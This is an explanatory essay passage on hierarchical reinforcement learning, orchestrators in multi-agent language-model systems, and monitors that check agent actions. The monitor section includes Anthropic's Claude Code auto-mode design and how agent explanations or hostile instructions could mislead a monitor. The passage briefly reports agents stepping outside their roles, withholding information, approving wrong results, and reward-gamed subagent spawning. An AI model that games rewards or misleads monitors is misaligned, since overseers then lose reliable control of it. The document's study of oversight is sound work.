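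But the manager's past experience goes out of date as the worker improves. Early in training, the manager might set a goal of moving 5 metres east, and the unskilled worker might move 2 metres north instead. If the manager trained on that record, it would learn that setting an eastward goal moves the robot north. HIRO therefore replaces the old goal with one that would make the current worker likely to repeat the same movements. It tries ten candidates: the original goal, the change that occurred, and eight random goals near that change. With this correction, simulated four-legged robots learned to push objects and use them to reach a target after a few million steps, equivalent to a few days of real time.

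### Options that last one step, and options that never end

When an agent learns options from the task's reward alone, it often degenerates into an ordinary agent with some unused parts. Either every option lasts a single step, so the manager chooses every move, or one option runs for the whole episode, so the manager has nothing left to decide.

The reward doesn't prevent this. In the four rooms, a 16-move route earns a reward of 1 whether the manager made one choice, two or 16. An agent that can observe everything relevant about its situation can get the best possible score by choosing single actions, so options can't raise that score.

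Option-critic's learning rule also tends to shorten options to a single step. It raises the probability of stopping when the current option is worth less than the best one. If continuing is worth 0.815 and the best option is worth 0.82, the difference is −0.005 and stopping becomes more likely. No option can be worth more than the best one, so the difference is never positive and the rule never makes stopping less likely.

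Bacon and colleagues countered this in their Atari experiments by adding 0.01 to the difference. In the example, the difference becomes +0.005, which makes the agent more likely to continue. Jean Harb and colleagues later justified such a margin as a "deliberation cost", a penalty for reconsidering, much like the cost term in the value of computation. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, notes that someone still has to choose the size of the penalty for each environment and lists a more general solution as an open problem.

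A single option comes to dominate for a different reason. According to *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020), only the best option in a given state gets updated, so it keeps improving while the others stay dormant, much as a router can end up sending most inputs to a few experts.

Training on several tasks may make an agent more likely to discover useful options. *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning* (2022) argues that an agent with more tasks than options can't keep one option for each task, so it does better with options that cover parts shared by several solutions. Going through a doorway is one such part.

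A manager can also take over the worker's job by controlling every detail. Suppose a robot arm uses five joints to turn a lever. Ideally, the manager would specify the lever's angle and the worker would coordinate the joints. But training may produce a worker that only relays five separate commands from the manager. Tjandrasuwita, Xu and colleagues (2024) discouraged this in *MeMo* by adding random noise to the manager's signal during training. The noise made detailed commands unreliable, so the worker had to learn the coordination. They found that reusing these workers in robots with more legs or fingers sped up learning.

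### Does the manager's choice matter?

HIRO solved tasks on which agents without a manager made almost no progress. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) tested four possible explanations. A hierarchy might make it easier to learn from experience, or it might help the agent explore and so collect better experience. Either benefit could come from making decisions that last longer, or from choosing among more meaningful actions, such as places to go instead of forces on joints.

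The experiments used four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to get through a maze, push a block out of its way, push a small block to a target, or push a block through a maze.

- **Changing the length of decisions.** HIRO's manager normally set a goal every ten steps. The researchers varied this number separately for learning and for exploration. For learning, any number above one worked about equally well. For exploration, longer commitments tended to help on three of the tasks, but even one-step goals allowed some progress.
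- **Sharing the experience.** They trained an ordinary "shadow" agent alongside HIRO, with 30% of its training data from HIRO's experience and 70% from its own. When it learned from rewards summed over three steps, it did about as well as HIRO, except for a slight drop in the maze. An ordinary agent that used summed rewards without HIRO's experience still made almost no progress.
- **Removing the manager.** In a method called Explore & Exploit, one ordinary agent pursued the task's reward and another walked towards randomly generated points. A random draw determined which of them controlled the robot for the next several steps. In Switching Ensemble, five ordinary agents all pursued the task's reward and took turns at random. Each method matched the hierarchical agents on three of the four tasks.

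Nachum and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit came from better exploration. The third test, Explore & Exploit, is the strongest evidence against the need for a clever manager, because it replaced the manager with a random process and the robot usually did just as well. The robot benefited from pursuing one goal for several steps, regardless of how the goal was chosen. It still benefited from a human decision, since the researchers had specified that goals should be positions on the floor.

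The tests covered one kind of robot and a few hierarchical designs, with five runs per condition. They didn't measure whether a manager helps an agent reuse its skills on a new task, which is one of the main reasons for wanting skills. Separate networks for separate policies also consistently worked better than one shared network, so dividing the system into modules was useful even when none of them was a manager.

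### Similar results in 2026

A manager that plans far ahead should be more useful in NetHack, a dungeon game that takes successful human players tens of thousands of turns. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) gave their agent five reward functions, one each for revealing the map, going back up a level, improving its armour, eating and gaining experience. The manager sets a weight for each reward and how long the weights apply, and the worker tries to maximise the weighted sum. A hungry character, for instance, might need a high weight on eating for the next 32 steps.

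After 40 billion steps, this agent scored higher than one whose manager had to pick a single reward at a time, and higher than ordinary agents, including one with a fixed bonus for going back up. The researchers attribute the hierarchy's gains to exploration rather than long-term planning. Performance barely changed when they varied how much the manager discounted later rewards, and a manager that looked roughly 100 steps ahead still beat an ordinary agent that looked roughly 2,000 steps ahead. This evidence is indirect, since it casts doubt on planning, the main alternative, but doesn't separately measure the effect of exploration.

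In *When Do Options Help?*, Liu and Jing (2026) retested option-critic in the four rooms, where adding options improves performance. They forced every option to end after one move, so the manager had to choose again at every step. Going from one option to eight still cut the expected number of steps from 963 to 123, compared with 117 when the agent learned when to end its options. The improvement therefore didn't depend on options lasting longer than one move.

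They traced it to a fault in the worker. With the original settings, the worker settles on the first action that looks good in a cell and hardly ever tries another. A typical option was stuck on a wrong action in about three fifths of the cells. With eight options, each was stuck about as often as before, but all eight were stuck in the same cell only 4% of the time, so the extra options served as backups.

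Liu and Jing then repaired the worker by making it take random actions 10% of the time during the second half of training. Under the original reward, this cut the expected number of steps with a single option from 307 to 55, about the same as with eight options without this change (56). In a version that penalized every move, workers that explored throughout training got worse as the number of options rose.

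The paper's claim that learned termination "contributes nothing" is slightly overstated. Under the original reward, learned termination reduced the number of steps by 12% to 24% with two options and increased it by 11% to 37% with eight. The grid is also tiny, though exploration could also make one option sufficient in neural-network experiments in a continuous space. The result is still a good reason to fix problems in the worker before crediting the manager with an improvement.

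### Managers that already know about sponges

A language model can propose subgoals without first discovering them through rewards. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), Michael Ahn and colleagues had a language model rate how useful each of a robot's skills would be as the next step. A separate model, trained by reinforcement learning, estimated the chance that each skill would succeed from the robot's current state. The robot multiplied the two numbers for each skill and ran the skill with the highest result.

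Suppose someone has spilled a drink and the sponge is in another room. The language model might rate "pick up the sponge" at 0.6 and "find a sponge" at 0.3. If the learned estimates of success are 0.05 and 0.9, the products are 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge. The product combines the language model's information about what sponges are for with the learned estimate's information about where the robot is, so neither component needs both.

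In *MaestroMotif* (2024), which also used NetHack, Martin Klissarov and colleagues had the language model do more. People described a few skills in ordinary language. The language model judged events in the game, and its judgments became a reward for training each skill. It also wrote code for when each skill could start and end, and for how to combine them. Because this code sets when skills end, the task's reward can't shrink them to a single step. As with ToolSelf, though, the manager's ability comes from the language model's training, so it may be much less useful in settings few people have written about. Orchestrators, which also assign work in words, depend on language models in the same way.

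### How much smaller is the manager's job?

In the four rooms, the manager made two decisions instead of 16, and it didn't have to learn how to move. A network and a training rule also fully specify its procedure, so it isn't a homunculus. The trained manager produces a subgoal without first deciding how to choose one, so the chain of control ends in a learned response. A fixed interval (in HIRO) or a learned termination function (in option-critic) determines when it chooses again.

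Finding the subgoals can still be as hard as the original task. Bacon and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, learning to reach subgoals takes as much data and computation as solving the whole problem. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025) say the field's main challenge is to discover how subgoals depend on each other and use that structure. Their method learns a causal graph of the subgoals and concentrates exploration on those that matter most for the final goal. This makes training more efficient, but finding the structure is still a substantial learning problem.

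A poor set of options also limits what even a perfect manager can achieve. Matthews and colleagues use a theorem by Ronan Fruit and Alessandro Lazaric that divides an agent's total loss into two parts:

total loss = loss while the manager learns + *T* × (*V*\* − *V*\*_Ω)

Here *T* is the number of steps, *V*\* is the best achievable average reward per step, and *V*\*_Ω is the best average with the available options. If *V*\* is 1.0 and *V*\*_Ω is 0.9, the agent loses 100 units of reward over 1,000 steps however well the manager chooses. Interrupting options early can recover some of this loss. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) separates the harm that committing to an option does while the agent is acting from the harm it does to learning, and reports that addressing both brings complementary gains.

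Designers can avoid fixing a list of options by letting the manager set any goal in a space, as HIRO does, but then they have to choose the space. Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, call this choice crucial. Position on the floor is an obvious candidate for a robot crossing a room, but which coordinates to use for drafting a contract is much less obvious.

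## Planners and orchestrators in language-model agents

A language model can state a subgoal in words, so developers don't have to define a space of possible goals in advance. Some developers use this ability in a fixed program that calls a language model for one small job after another. Others use a language model as an orchestrator that directs other agents.

### Six prompts in a fixed loop

*Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (Mondal, Webb and Momennejad, 2023) started from the observation that GPT-4 and similar models didn't reliably use what they knew when planning. Asked to plan a route through a set of rooms, the models often went through doors that didn't exist, even though they could correctly say whether two rooms were connected when asked separately.

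The Modular Agentic Planner (MAP) therefore asks each question separately. It has six modules, each of which is GPT-4 with its own instructions and, on most tasks, two or three worked examples:

- **The TaskDecomposer** proposes a subgoal on the way to the final goal.
- **The Actor** proposes actions.
- **The Monitor** checks the actions against the rules. If one is invalid, it explains why and the Actor tries again.
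- **The Predictor** works out what an action would lead to.
- **The Evaluator** estimates how many more steps the goal would take from there.
- **The Orchestrator** judges whether the agent has reached the current goal.

An ordinary program determines which module runs next. The Orchestrator module has a narrower job than most orchestrators because the TaskDecomposer splits the task and the program assigns the work.

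One test was a version of the Tower of Hanoi with lists in place of pegs and numbers in place of discs. Only the last number in a list can move, and it can only join a list that is empty or contains smaller numbers. Suppose list A contains 0, 1 and 2, and the goal is to move them to list C in the same order.

1. The TaskDecomposer proposes getting 1 and 2 into list B, which would free 0 to move to C.
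2. The Actor proposes two moves, 2 to B and 2 to C, and the Monitor accepts both. It would have rejected moving 1, because 2 comes after it.
3. The Predictor writes out the lists after each move. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 from both results, which gives four positions two moves ahead.
4. The Evaluator estimates how far each position is from the subgoal. Moving 2 to C and then 1 to B leaves only one more move, so the program picks "2 to C" as the next action.
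5. The Orchestrator compares the new lists with the subgoal. They don't match yet, so the program goes back to step 2.

After the subgoal, the program works toward the final goal in the same way. It stops when the Orchestrator classifies the goal as reached, or when the plan reaches a maximum length. The maximum was ten moves for puzzles with three numbers, and the puzzle above takes seven. In tests from the PlanBench benchmark, the maximum was four more than the number of actions in the known solution, a number that wouldn't be available for a new problem.

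### What the modules added

GPT-4 is far behind current models, but these results are still useful for comparing ways of organising the same model. On mystery Blocksworld, a PlanBench puzzle that gives arbitrary names to the objects and actions, MAP solved 27.4% of problems. GPT-4 with chain-of-thought prompting, which shows it examples of step-by-step reasoning, solved 10.6%. MAP ran without tree search or the TaskDecomposer on this puzzle, so the gain came from the other modules and their prompts. Without the examples in those prompts, MAP's score fell to 8.2%, compared with 0.2% for GPT-4 alone.

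Mondal and colleagues also removed modules one at a time, using 24 Tower of Hanoi problems with three numbers.

| Version | Problems solved | Invalid moves |
|---|---|---|
| Full MAP | 74% | 0% |
| No TaskDecomposer | 50% | 0% |
| No tree search | 32% | 0% |
| No Monitor | 27% | 31% |

The Monitor has the clearest effect. Without it, nearly a third of the moves broke the rules, while the other reduced versions made no invalid moves.

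The designers gave the TaskDecomposer a strategy called goal recursion, which is to move the smaller discs out of the way before moving the largest. This is a good part of what a planner has to discover. To find out how much it mattered, the researchers gave the same strategy to the simpler methods. Chain of thought improved from 42% to 50%, well short of MAP's 74%. Without its TaskDecomposer, and therefore without the strategy, MAP also solved 50% on this puzzle. The test had 24 problems, so the gap between 50% and 74% is about six problems.

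MAP made an average of 43 calls to GPT-4 per problem, whereas chain of thought needs one. More calls alone don't explain the improvement, since two other methods that make many calls did much worse. A debate between several copies of GPT-4 solved 25%, and a simpler tree search averaged 6%. But when the rewards in a route-finding task changed halfway through, MAP solved 48% of problems and chain of thought solved 54%.

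In the logs of one run, MAP failed on six problems, and the Actor and the Evaluator made mistakes in all of them. In five, the plan returned to a position it had already visited. A few lines of code could have detected the repetition, but the loop did not check for it.

### Small jobs for whole language models

In Dennett's terms, MAP only half discharges its homunculus. It splits the puzzle into much simpler tasks, such as checking one move, but it gives those tasks to GPT-4, which could attempt the whole puzzle by itself.

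MAP and chain of thought used the same model, so the difference in their results has to come from how the designers organised the calls and what they put in the prompts. The loop helps explain that difference, but it doesn't explain how GPT-4 recognises an invalid move, and every module relies on some ability of that kind.

How much this matters depends on the module. In the Tower of Hanoi, a programmer could replace the Monitor with a check of two conditions and the Predictor with code that moves a number from one list to another, so neither module needs intelligence for that task. MAP also answers questions such as "Did Aristotle own a laptop?", which require working out the relevant facts and combining them. Nobody can write a short program for that, so the model's training has to explain how MAP answers them. MAP's advantage over chain of thought was also smaller on these questions, at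 87.7% to 84.7%.

Giving the jobs to a weaker model also tests whether they are really smaller. With Llama3-70B in every module, MAP solved 50% of the three-number Tower of Hanoi problems. The same model solved 29% with chain of thought, and GPT-4 solved 46% with its best simple prompt. The loop therefore lets a weaker model do roughly what a stronger one did alone. The model's ability still matters, since GPT-4 in the same loop solved 74%.

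The most reasonable conclusion is that the loop improves an ability GPT-4 already has from its training. There is no vicious regress, because GPT-4 can judge a move without another MAP inside it. But MAP explains less about how a machine can plan at all than its diagram of six modules suggests.

### Anthropic's research system

In MAP, people wrote the loop in advance. The system described in Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) leaves much more of this work to a language model. A lead agent reads the user's question, makes a plan and creates subagents that search for information in parallel. It then reads their findings and decides whether to create more subagents or write the answer.

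The lead agent was poor at judging how much work a question needed, and early versions sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple query. Anthropic's engineers added guidelines to its prompt: one agent for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. They also found that vague assignments led subagents to repeat each other's searches, so they instructed the lead agent to give each subagent an objective, an output format and clear boundaries. Final control still rests with the lead agent's learned judgement, which people correct with rules of thumb.

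On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. The comparison doesn't isolate the orchestrator's contribution, because the team may have done better mainly by using more tokens. Anthropic reported that such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many. It also found that token use explained 80% of the variation in performance on a test of web browsing.

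### One agent or several, on the same budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents and teams more fairly by giving both the same computing budget, tools and prompts. They tested 260 configurations, combining five ways of organising the work with up to nine models on six benchmarks. The table shows the averages.

| Arrangement | Who communicates | Tasks solved | Turns per task |
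|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Independent | Nobody, and a final step joins the answers | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Decentralised | All agents, in debates | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Centralised | Each agent with an orchestrator | 46.3% | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | Agents with the orchestrator and each other | 45.2% | 44.3 |

On average, then, an orchestrator made almost no difference, but it helped a great deal on some tasks and hurt a great deal on others. On questions for financial analysts, the centralised team raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. The orchestrator could send one agent to read regulatory news, another to read company filings and a third to study operations, because none of them needed the others' results.

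On PlanCraft, a test of making objects in Minecraft, every team did worse than a single agent. The single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, compared with 28.2% for a team with an orchestrator and 17.0% for independent agents. The steps have to be done in order because each action changes what is possible next. In one example, a single agent looked up the recipe for a stone wall, moved the materials and made the wall in three turns. The orchestrator assigned the recipe lookup to one agent and the crafting to another, and had a third check an inventory that every agent could already see. Messages between the agents used up tokens that they needed for reasoning.

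So the orchestrator's most important decision may be whether to split the task at all. Kim and colleagues offer a rule of thumb: extra agents bring diminishing and often negative returns once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all the results. Leaving out its smaller terms, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236*P*,

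where *P* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect reaches zero when *P* is 0.040 / 0.236, or 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

The threshold is uncertain. Given the data, the true value of the 0.040 could be zero or even negative. The researchers also ran a stricter analysis, which allows for similarity among results from the same benchmark, and they treat the 0.236 as a pattern that this analysis does not confirm. The analysis does clearly support a different and less surprising claim, that tasks a single agent does well tend to go well under other arrangements too. The threshold has better support from two benchmarks of programming and command-line work, where it gave the right answer for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

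The full formula explains only part of the variation in success, with a cross-validated R² of 0.373, where 1 would mean perfect prediction of held-back results. It is better at ranking the arrangements, and picked the best one for 87% of held-back configurations, against 20% for a random choice. But those configurations came from the same six benchmarks, and the formula predicted success rates poorly when the researchers held back a whole benchmark.

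A smaller experiment bears on whether the orchestrator must be as capable as the whole system. The researchers mixed strong and weak models from the same company on a web-browsing test. For all three companies, strong workers with a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers with a strong orchestrator, which suggests that directing the search was easier than carrying it out. But for OpenAI's and Google's models, the mixed teams did worse than teams made up entirely of strong models, so the orchestrator's ability still mattered.

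### How errors add up

A team of agents can fail in more places than a single agent can, and an orchestrator might catch some of the errors. Suppose a task has ten subtasks, each with an independent 5% chance of failing, and the whole task fails if any subtask does. The probability that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the task fails about 40% of the time.

Now suppose all results pass through a hub that catches and corrects three quarters of the errors. Each subtask then leaves an error in the final result 1.25% of the time, and the whole task fails with probability 1 − 0.9875¹⁰, or about 12%.

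This calculation assumes that the subtasks fail independently, that every correction is right, and that the hub makes no mistakes of its own. The next table relaxes the last assumption.

| Hub | Chance that the task fails |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Catches three quarters of errors | 12% |
| Also splits 5% of tasks wrongly | 16% |
| Also spoils 1% of correct results | 20% |
| Also spoils 4% of correct results | 40% |

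Each of the last three rows adds one fault to the hub in the second row. The hub's benefit disappears if it splits about a third of tasks wrongly, or if it spoils only about 4% of correct results. Correct results outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so even a low rate of false alarms can do a lot of damage. These figures don't show whether a language model can check work that accurately, and a model may miss errors made by another copy of itself.

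Catching three quarters of the errors is probably optimistic. Kim and colleagues found that teams that used an orchestrator or a debate made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent. If the hub removed only that share, the task in the example would still fail 33% of the time.

The paper's measure of "error amplification" was 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for teams with a central orchestrator. It estimates the extra work that errors caused, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, rather than how often the agents failed. The failure rates were much closer together, at 53% for a single agent, 63% for independent agents and 54% for the centralised team.

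Error amplification also had no significant effect of its own in a regression that included the other measures of coordination (*p* = 0.658). It did interact significantly with single-agent success (*p* = 0.022), which suggests that it does more harm on tasks that one agent already does well. The study therefore gives good evidence that an orchestrator avoids the losses of an uncoordinated team, but much weaker evidence that it does so by catching errors.

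### Why teams of agents fail

Mert Cemri and colleagues looked at failures directly in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by classifying what went wrong in the logs of agent teams. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives the size of their collection as 1,642 logs from seven software frameworks. Their taxonomy has 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

- **System design.** For example, an agent ignores part of the task or steps outside its assigned role.
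- **Misalignment between agents.** An agent withholds information, ignores another agent's contribution, or guesses when it should have asked for clarification.
- **Verification.** The team stops too early, or an agent approves a wrong result.

According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the groups account for about 42%, 37% and 21% of failures in an analysis of just over 200 logs. These figures are shares of failures, so they don't measure how often teams fail.

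Verification matters most when an orchestrator decides whether to stop, because accepting a bad result ends the work with the error still in it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents estimating a probability for a prediction market. The later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence, and the chain produced a confident forecast anyway. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to its own agents and found that verification failures strongly predicted failed tasks, though this is partly true by definition, since an agent can approve a wrong answer only if there is one.

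*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' view that better models won't be enough to fix these problems, since even organisations of capable people can fail if they are badly structured. The comparison is plausible for failures such as withheld information, but the logs come from models of 2025 or earlier, so we can't be sure from them how better models will behave. A better model might also make the team unnecessary, which would fit the finding that extra agents help less when one agent already does well.

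Some newer systems have no common orchestrator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the agents in Cemri and colleagues' systems shared an orchestrator and a workspace, and extends the classification to agents that work for different people and keep private information. These agents fail in new ways, such as never discovering that another agent has the ability the task needs.

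### Training an orchestrator

Developers can train an orchestrator by reinforcement learning instead of writing guidelines for it. In *AOrchestra* (2026), the orchestrator can act for itself, delegate a subtask or finish. When it delegates, it creates a new agent by specifying its instructions, context, tools and model. Training rewards successful tasks and can subtract a penalty for cost. The orchestrator in *E³-Orch* (2026) sets a milestone, splits it into subtasks and chooses a worker for each from a list of their abilities, costs and tools. Once it has the results, it decides whether to plan another round or give a final answer. In both systems, as in a trained router, the chain of supervision ends with a learned response.

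These orchestrators face the same credit assignment problem as other managers. Their hierarchy can also collapse, as it does when a single option runs for a whole episode. If badly directed workers produce poor results early in training, an orchestrator may start doing everything itself and never learn that delegation could help.

Moonshot AI tried to prevent this when it trained the orchestrator of Kimi K2.5, which can create up to 100 subagents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives the reward as

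*r*(performance) + λ₁*r*(parallel) + λ₂*r*(finish).

The second term rewards the orchestrator for running subagents in parallel. By itself, this would encourage it to create subagents that do nothing useful, so the third term rewards finished subtasks. Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ during training, so the reward came to depend mainly on the quality of the result. It also kept the subagents fixed at first so that the orchestrator didn't have to adapt to changes in them.

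Moonshot measured speed by "critical steps", which count the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each round. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to assign 20 steps of work to three subagents. Splitting the work into 12, 5 and 3 steps gives a total of 1 + 12 = 13, while splitting it into 7, 7 and 6 gives 1 + 7 = 8. Adding a fourth subagent that does nothing leaves the total unchanged, so the orchestrator lowers the total only by dividing the work well. Moonshot has not published the full algorithm, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

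In the newest method, from *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (October 2026), a subagent can keep working while it asks the orchestrator for different tools or instructions. If a subagent asks for access to a calendar, for example, the orchestrator should probably have provided it at the start. Training uses these requests to identify which earlier assignment was at fault, so the orchestrator doesn't have to learn everything from the final result. Allowing requests raised task success by an average of 9.1% relative to the strongest alternative on three benchmarks, and the training method improved small orchestrators by an average of 10.0% relative to existing training methods. The method should work best when subagents can tell what they are missing, because a subagent that continues confidently with the wrong tools sends no request for the orchestrator to learn from.

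### A language model that calls itself

In the homunculus objection, an agent contains a copy of itself. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab deliberately built something close to this in *Recursive Language Models* (2025) to process texts too long for a model to read at once. The system stores the text in a programming environment, and the top-level model, called the root, initially receives only a description, such as the text's length and its first few words. The root then writes code that can examine the text, split it and call a language model on the pieces.

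Suppose the text contains 5,000 customer messages, and the user wants to know how many complain about late delivery. The root prints a few messages to check their format. It writes a loop that sends 50 messages at a time to another model, then adds up the 100 counts. When it stores the total in a variable named "Final", the program stops and returns the total.

The called model could be another recursive system, with its own environment and its own calls. A fixed depth limit prevents this from going on forever. At a limit of 1, the root can call only ordinary models, and at 2, the models it calls can make calls too. Unlike 3-Lisp's tower of interpreters, the chain ends because the designer set a limit. The number of calls can still grow quickly. If every model made 100 calls, a limit of 1 would allow 100 calls at the lowest level, 2 would allow 10,000, and 3 would allow a million.

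Zhang and colleagues tested different limits on several tasks. The table shows the scores for two of them: comparing pairs of entries in a long list and answering questions about a large codebase.

| Depth limit | GPT-5, pairs | GPT-5, code | Qwen3-Coder, pairs | Qwen3-Coder, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no calls) | 43.9 | 58.0 | 17.3 | 66.0 |
| 1 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 23.1 | 56.0 |
| 2 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 19.0 | 54.0 |
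| 3 | 76.0 | 58.0 | 21.1 | 44.0 |

GPT-5 scored only 0.1 on the pairs task when it read the list directly, so much of the gain came from the programming environment, even without any calls. More depth also helped GPT-5 a great deal on this task, which has 20 questions. Qwen3-Coder got steadily worse on the code questions as depth increased, although depth helped it with web research. The researchers attribute its poorer average results to its frequent coding mistakes. With deeper recursion, the models it calls also have to write code, so more can go wrong.

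*Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with two other models, tested a recursion depth limit of 2 and reported redundant calls, long delays and a very large increase in token use. Even with a limit of 1, the recursive systems did worse than ordinary models on simple searches. The best depth therefore depends on the model and the task, and someone still has to choose it.

The depth limit also doesn't help the root find a good way to split the task. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% by itself, 50.6% as a recursive system, and 65.6% as a recursive system with hints from the researchers on how to break down the problems. In mathematics, recursion without hints lowered the score from 26.0% to 5.6%, while recursion with hints raised it to 32.0%. Training can supply some of this skill. After Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 recorded runs of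 a larger one, it improved by a median of 28% across four tasks outside its training data.

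## Models that monitor other models

An orchestrator that decides when work is finished has to tell good results from bad ones. Many developers use a separate monitor for this, often another language model. The Monitor in the Modular Agentic Planner only had to compare moves with the rules of a puzzle, but monitors for coding agents have to answer vaguer questions, such as whether a user who asked for a tidier project would want a folder deleted.

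### The parts of a monitor

The designer of a monitor has to decide what it sees, how it scores that evidence, which scores raise an alarm and what happens next. The evidence can come from several places:

- **Output**, such as a finished program. The monitor can test it, but may not learn how the model made it.
- **Actions**, such as commands and web requests. These have real effects, but the reason for an action isn't always obvious from the command.
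- **Written reasoning**, a reasoning model's chain of thought. It can reveal a plan early, if the model writes the plan down.
- **Activations**, the numbers inside the network as it runs. A small classifier can read them cheaply, but someone first has to train it on examples of the behaviour it should detect.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that looks mainly at actions. Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, by default asked users before it ran commands or changed files, and they approved 93% of its requests. In auto mode, a monitor answers most of these requests instead. For example, if a user types "clean up old branches" and the agent issues a command to delete several branches (parallel versions of the code) from a shared server, the monitor may decide whether to allow it.

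1. Fixed rules let harmless actions through, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project. Deleting shared branches doesn't qualify, so the command goes to the monitor.
2. The monitor, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. The software removes the agent's explanations and the results of earlier commands.
3. A fast filter answers yes or no in a single token. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking.
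4. If the filter flags the command, the same model reads the same input again and reasons in writing. It checks the command against more than 20 rules about what to block, then against a list of exceptions, then against what the user authorised. This deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer, so the monitor blocks it.
5. The agent receives the refusal with a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks the user. If no user is available, it shuts the agent down.

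Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the monitor because they could lead it to a bad decision. It also hides the results of commands, which keeps out hostile instructions from web pages and files. When the engineers showed the monitor both, it did worse on their test of real dangerous actions. When they showed it only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

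A subagent receives the orchestrator's instructions where a user's message would normally appear, so any instruction looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the monitor when the orchestrator delegates the task, while the user's original words are still available for comparison.

### How sure should a monitor be?

A monitor that flags everything misses nothing, but people soon stop listening to it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI handled this trade-off in a model that reviews code. They wanted comments that maximise

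*p* × *S* − *C* − (1 − *p*) × *F*,

where *p* is the chance that the comment is right, *S* is what a correct comment saves, *C* is the cost of checking it and *F* is the damage from a false alarm.

Suppose catching a bug now saves an hour of later work, checking the comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. If the reviewer estimates a probability *p* that the bug is real, commenting saves an expected 60*p* − 5 − 10(1 − *p*), or 70*p* − 15, minutes, so the reviewer should comment when *p* is above about 21%. For a spelling mistake that would take 2 minutes to fix later, commenting loses time even when *p* is 100%.

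The right threshold for flagging a mistake depends on who has to deal with the alarm. When OpenAI trains a model to write code, its automated checks flag possible mistakes much more freely than its reviewer for programmers does, because a false alarm during training doesn't interrupt a programmer. For this reason, Trębacz and colleagues treat reviewing code for programmers as a separate task.

### When most alarms are false

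Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It raises 90 real alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are real.

The monitor still helps, because someone now has to review 1,089 actions instead of 100,000. But at five minutes each, that takes about 91 hours, and the reviewer needs the judgement that the monitor lacked. Most of the remaining difficulty has moved to the reviewer, who also never sees the ten harmful actions that the monitor missed. If the agent improves and only 10 of its 100,000 actions are harmful, the same monitor raises about 1,009 alarms, and fewer than 1% of them flag harmful actions.

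The next table compares different monitors on the same 100 harmful actions. The last two rows use error rates that Anthropic measured for auto mode, but the number of harmful actions is still invented.

| Monitor | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Stricter threshold: catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 70 | 100 | 41% |
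| Auto mode's fast filter alone | 93 | 8,492 | 1% |
| Auto mode's filter and written reasoning | 83 | 400 | 17% |

Reasoning about the flagged actions removes about 95% of the false alarms but adds ten misses. Most of the remaining alarms would still be false. This is tolerable in auto mode because the agent handles most refusals itself, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. A monitor that woke an engineer each time would need a far lower false-alarm rate.

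### When checking is easier than producing

A monitor makes a problem smaller if checking an answer takes less ability or effort than producing one. For example, someone looking for two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 could try dividing it by each prime number in order, and would succeed on the 23rd try, with 83. Checking that 83 × 97 equals 8,051 takes one multiplication.

Checking a summary of a 300-page contract for omissions is much harder. The checker has to read the contract and work out which clauses matter, which is most of the work of writing the summary. A monitor that skipped this could catch a clumsy sentence or a wrong date, but it couldn't detect that a penalty clause was missing.

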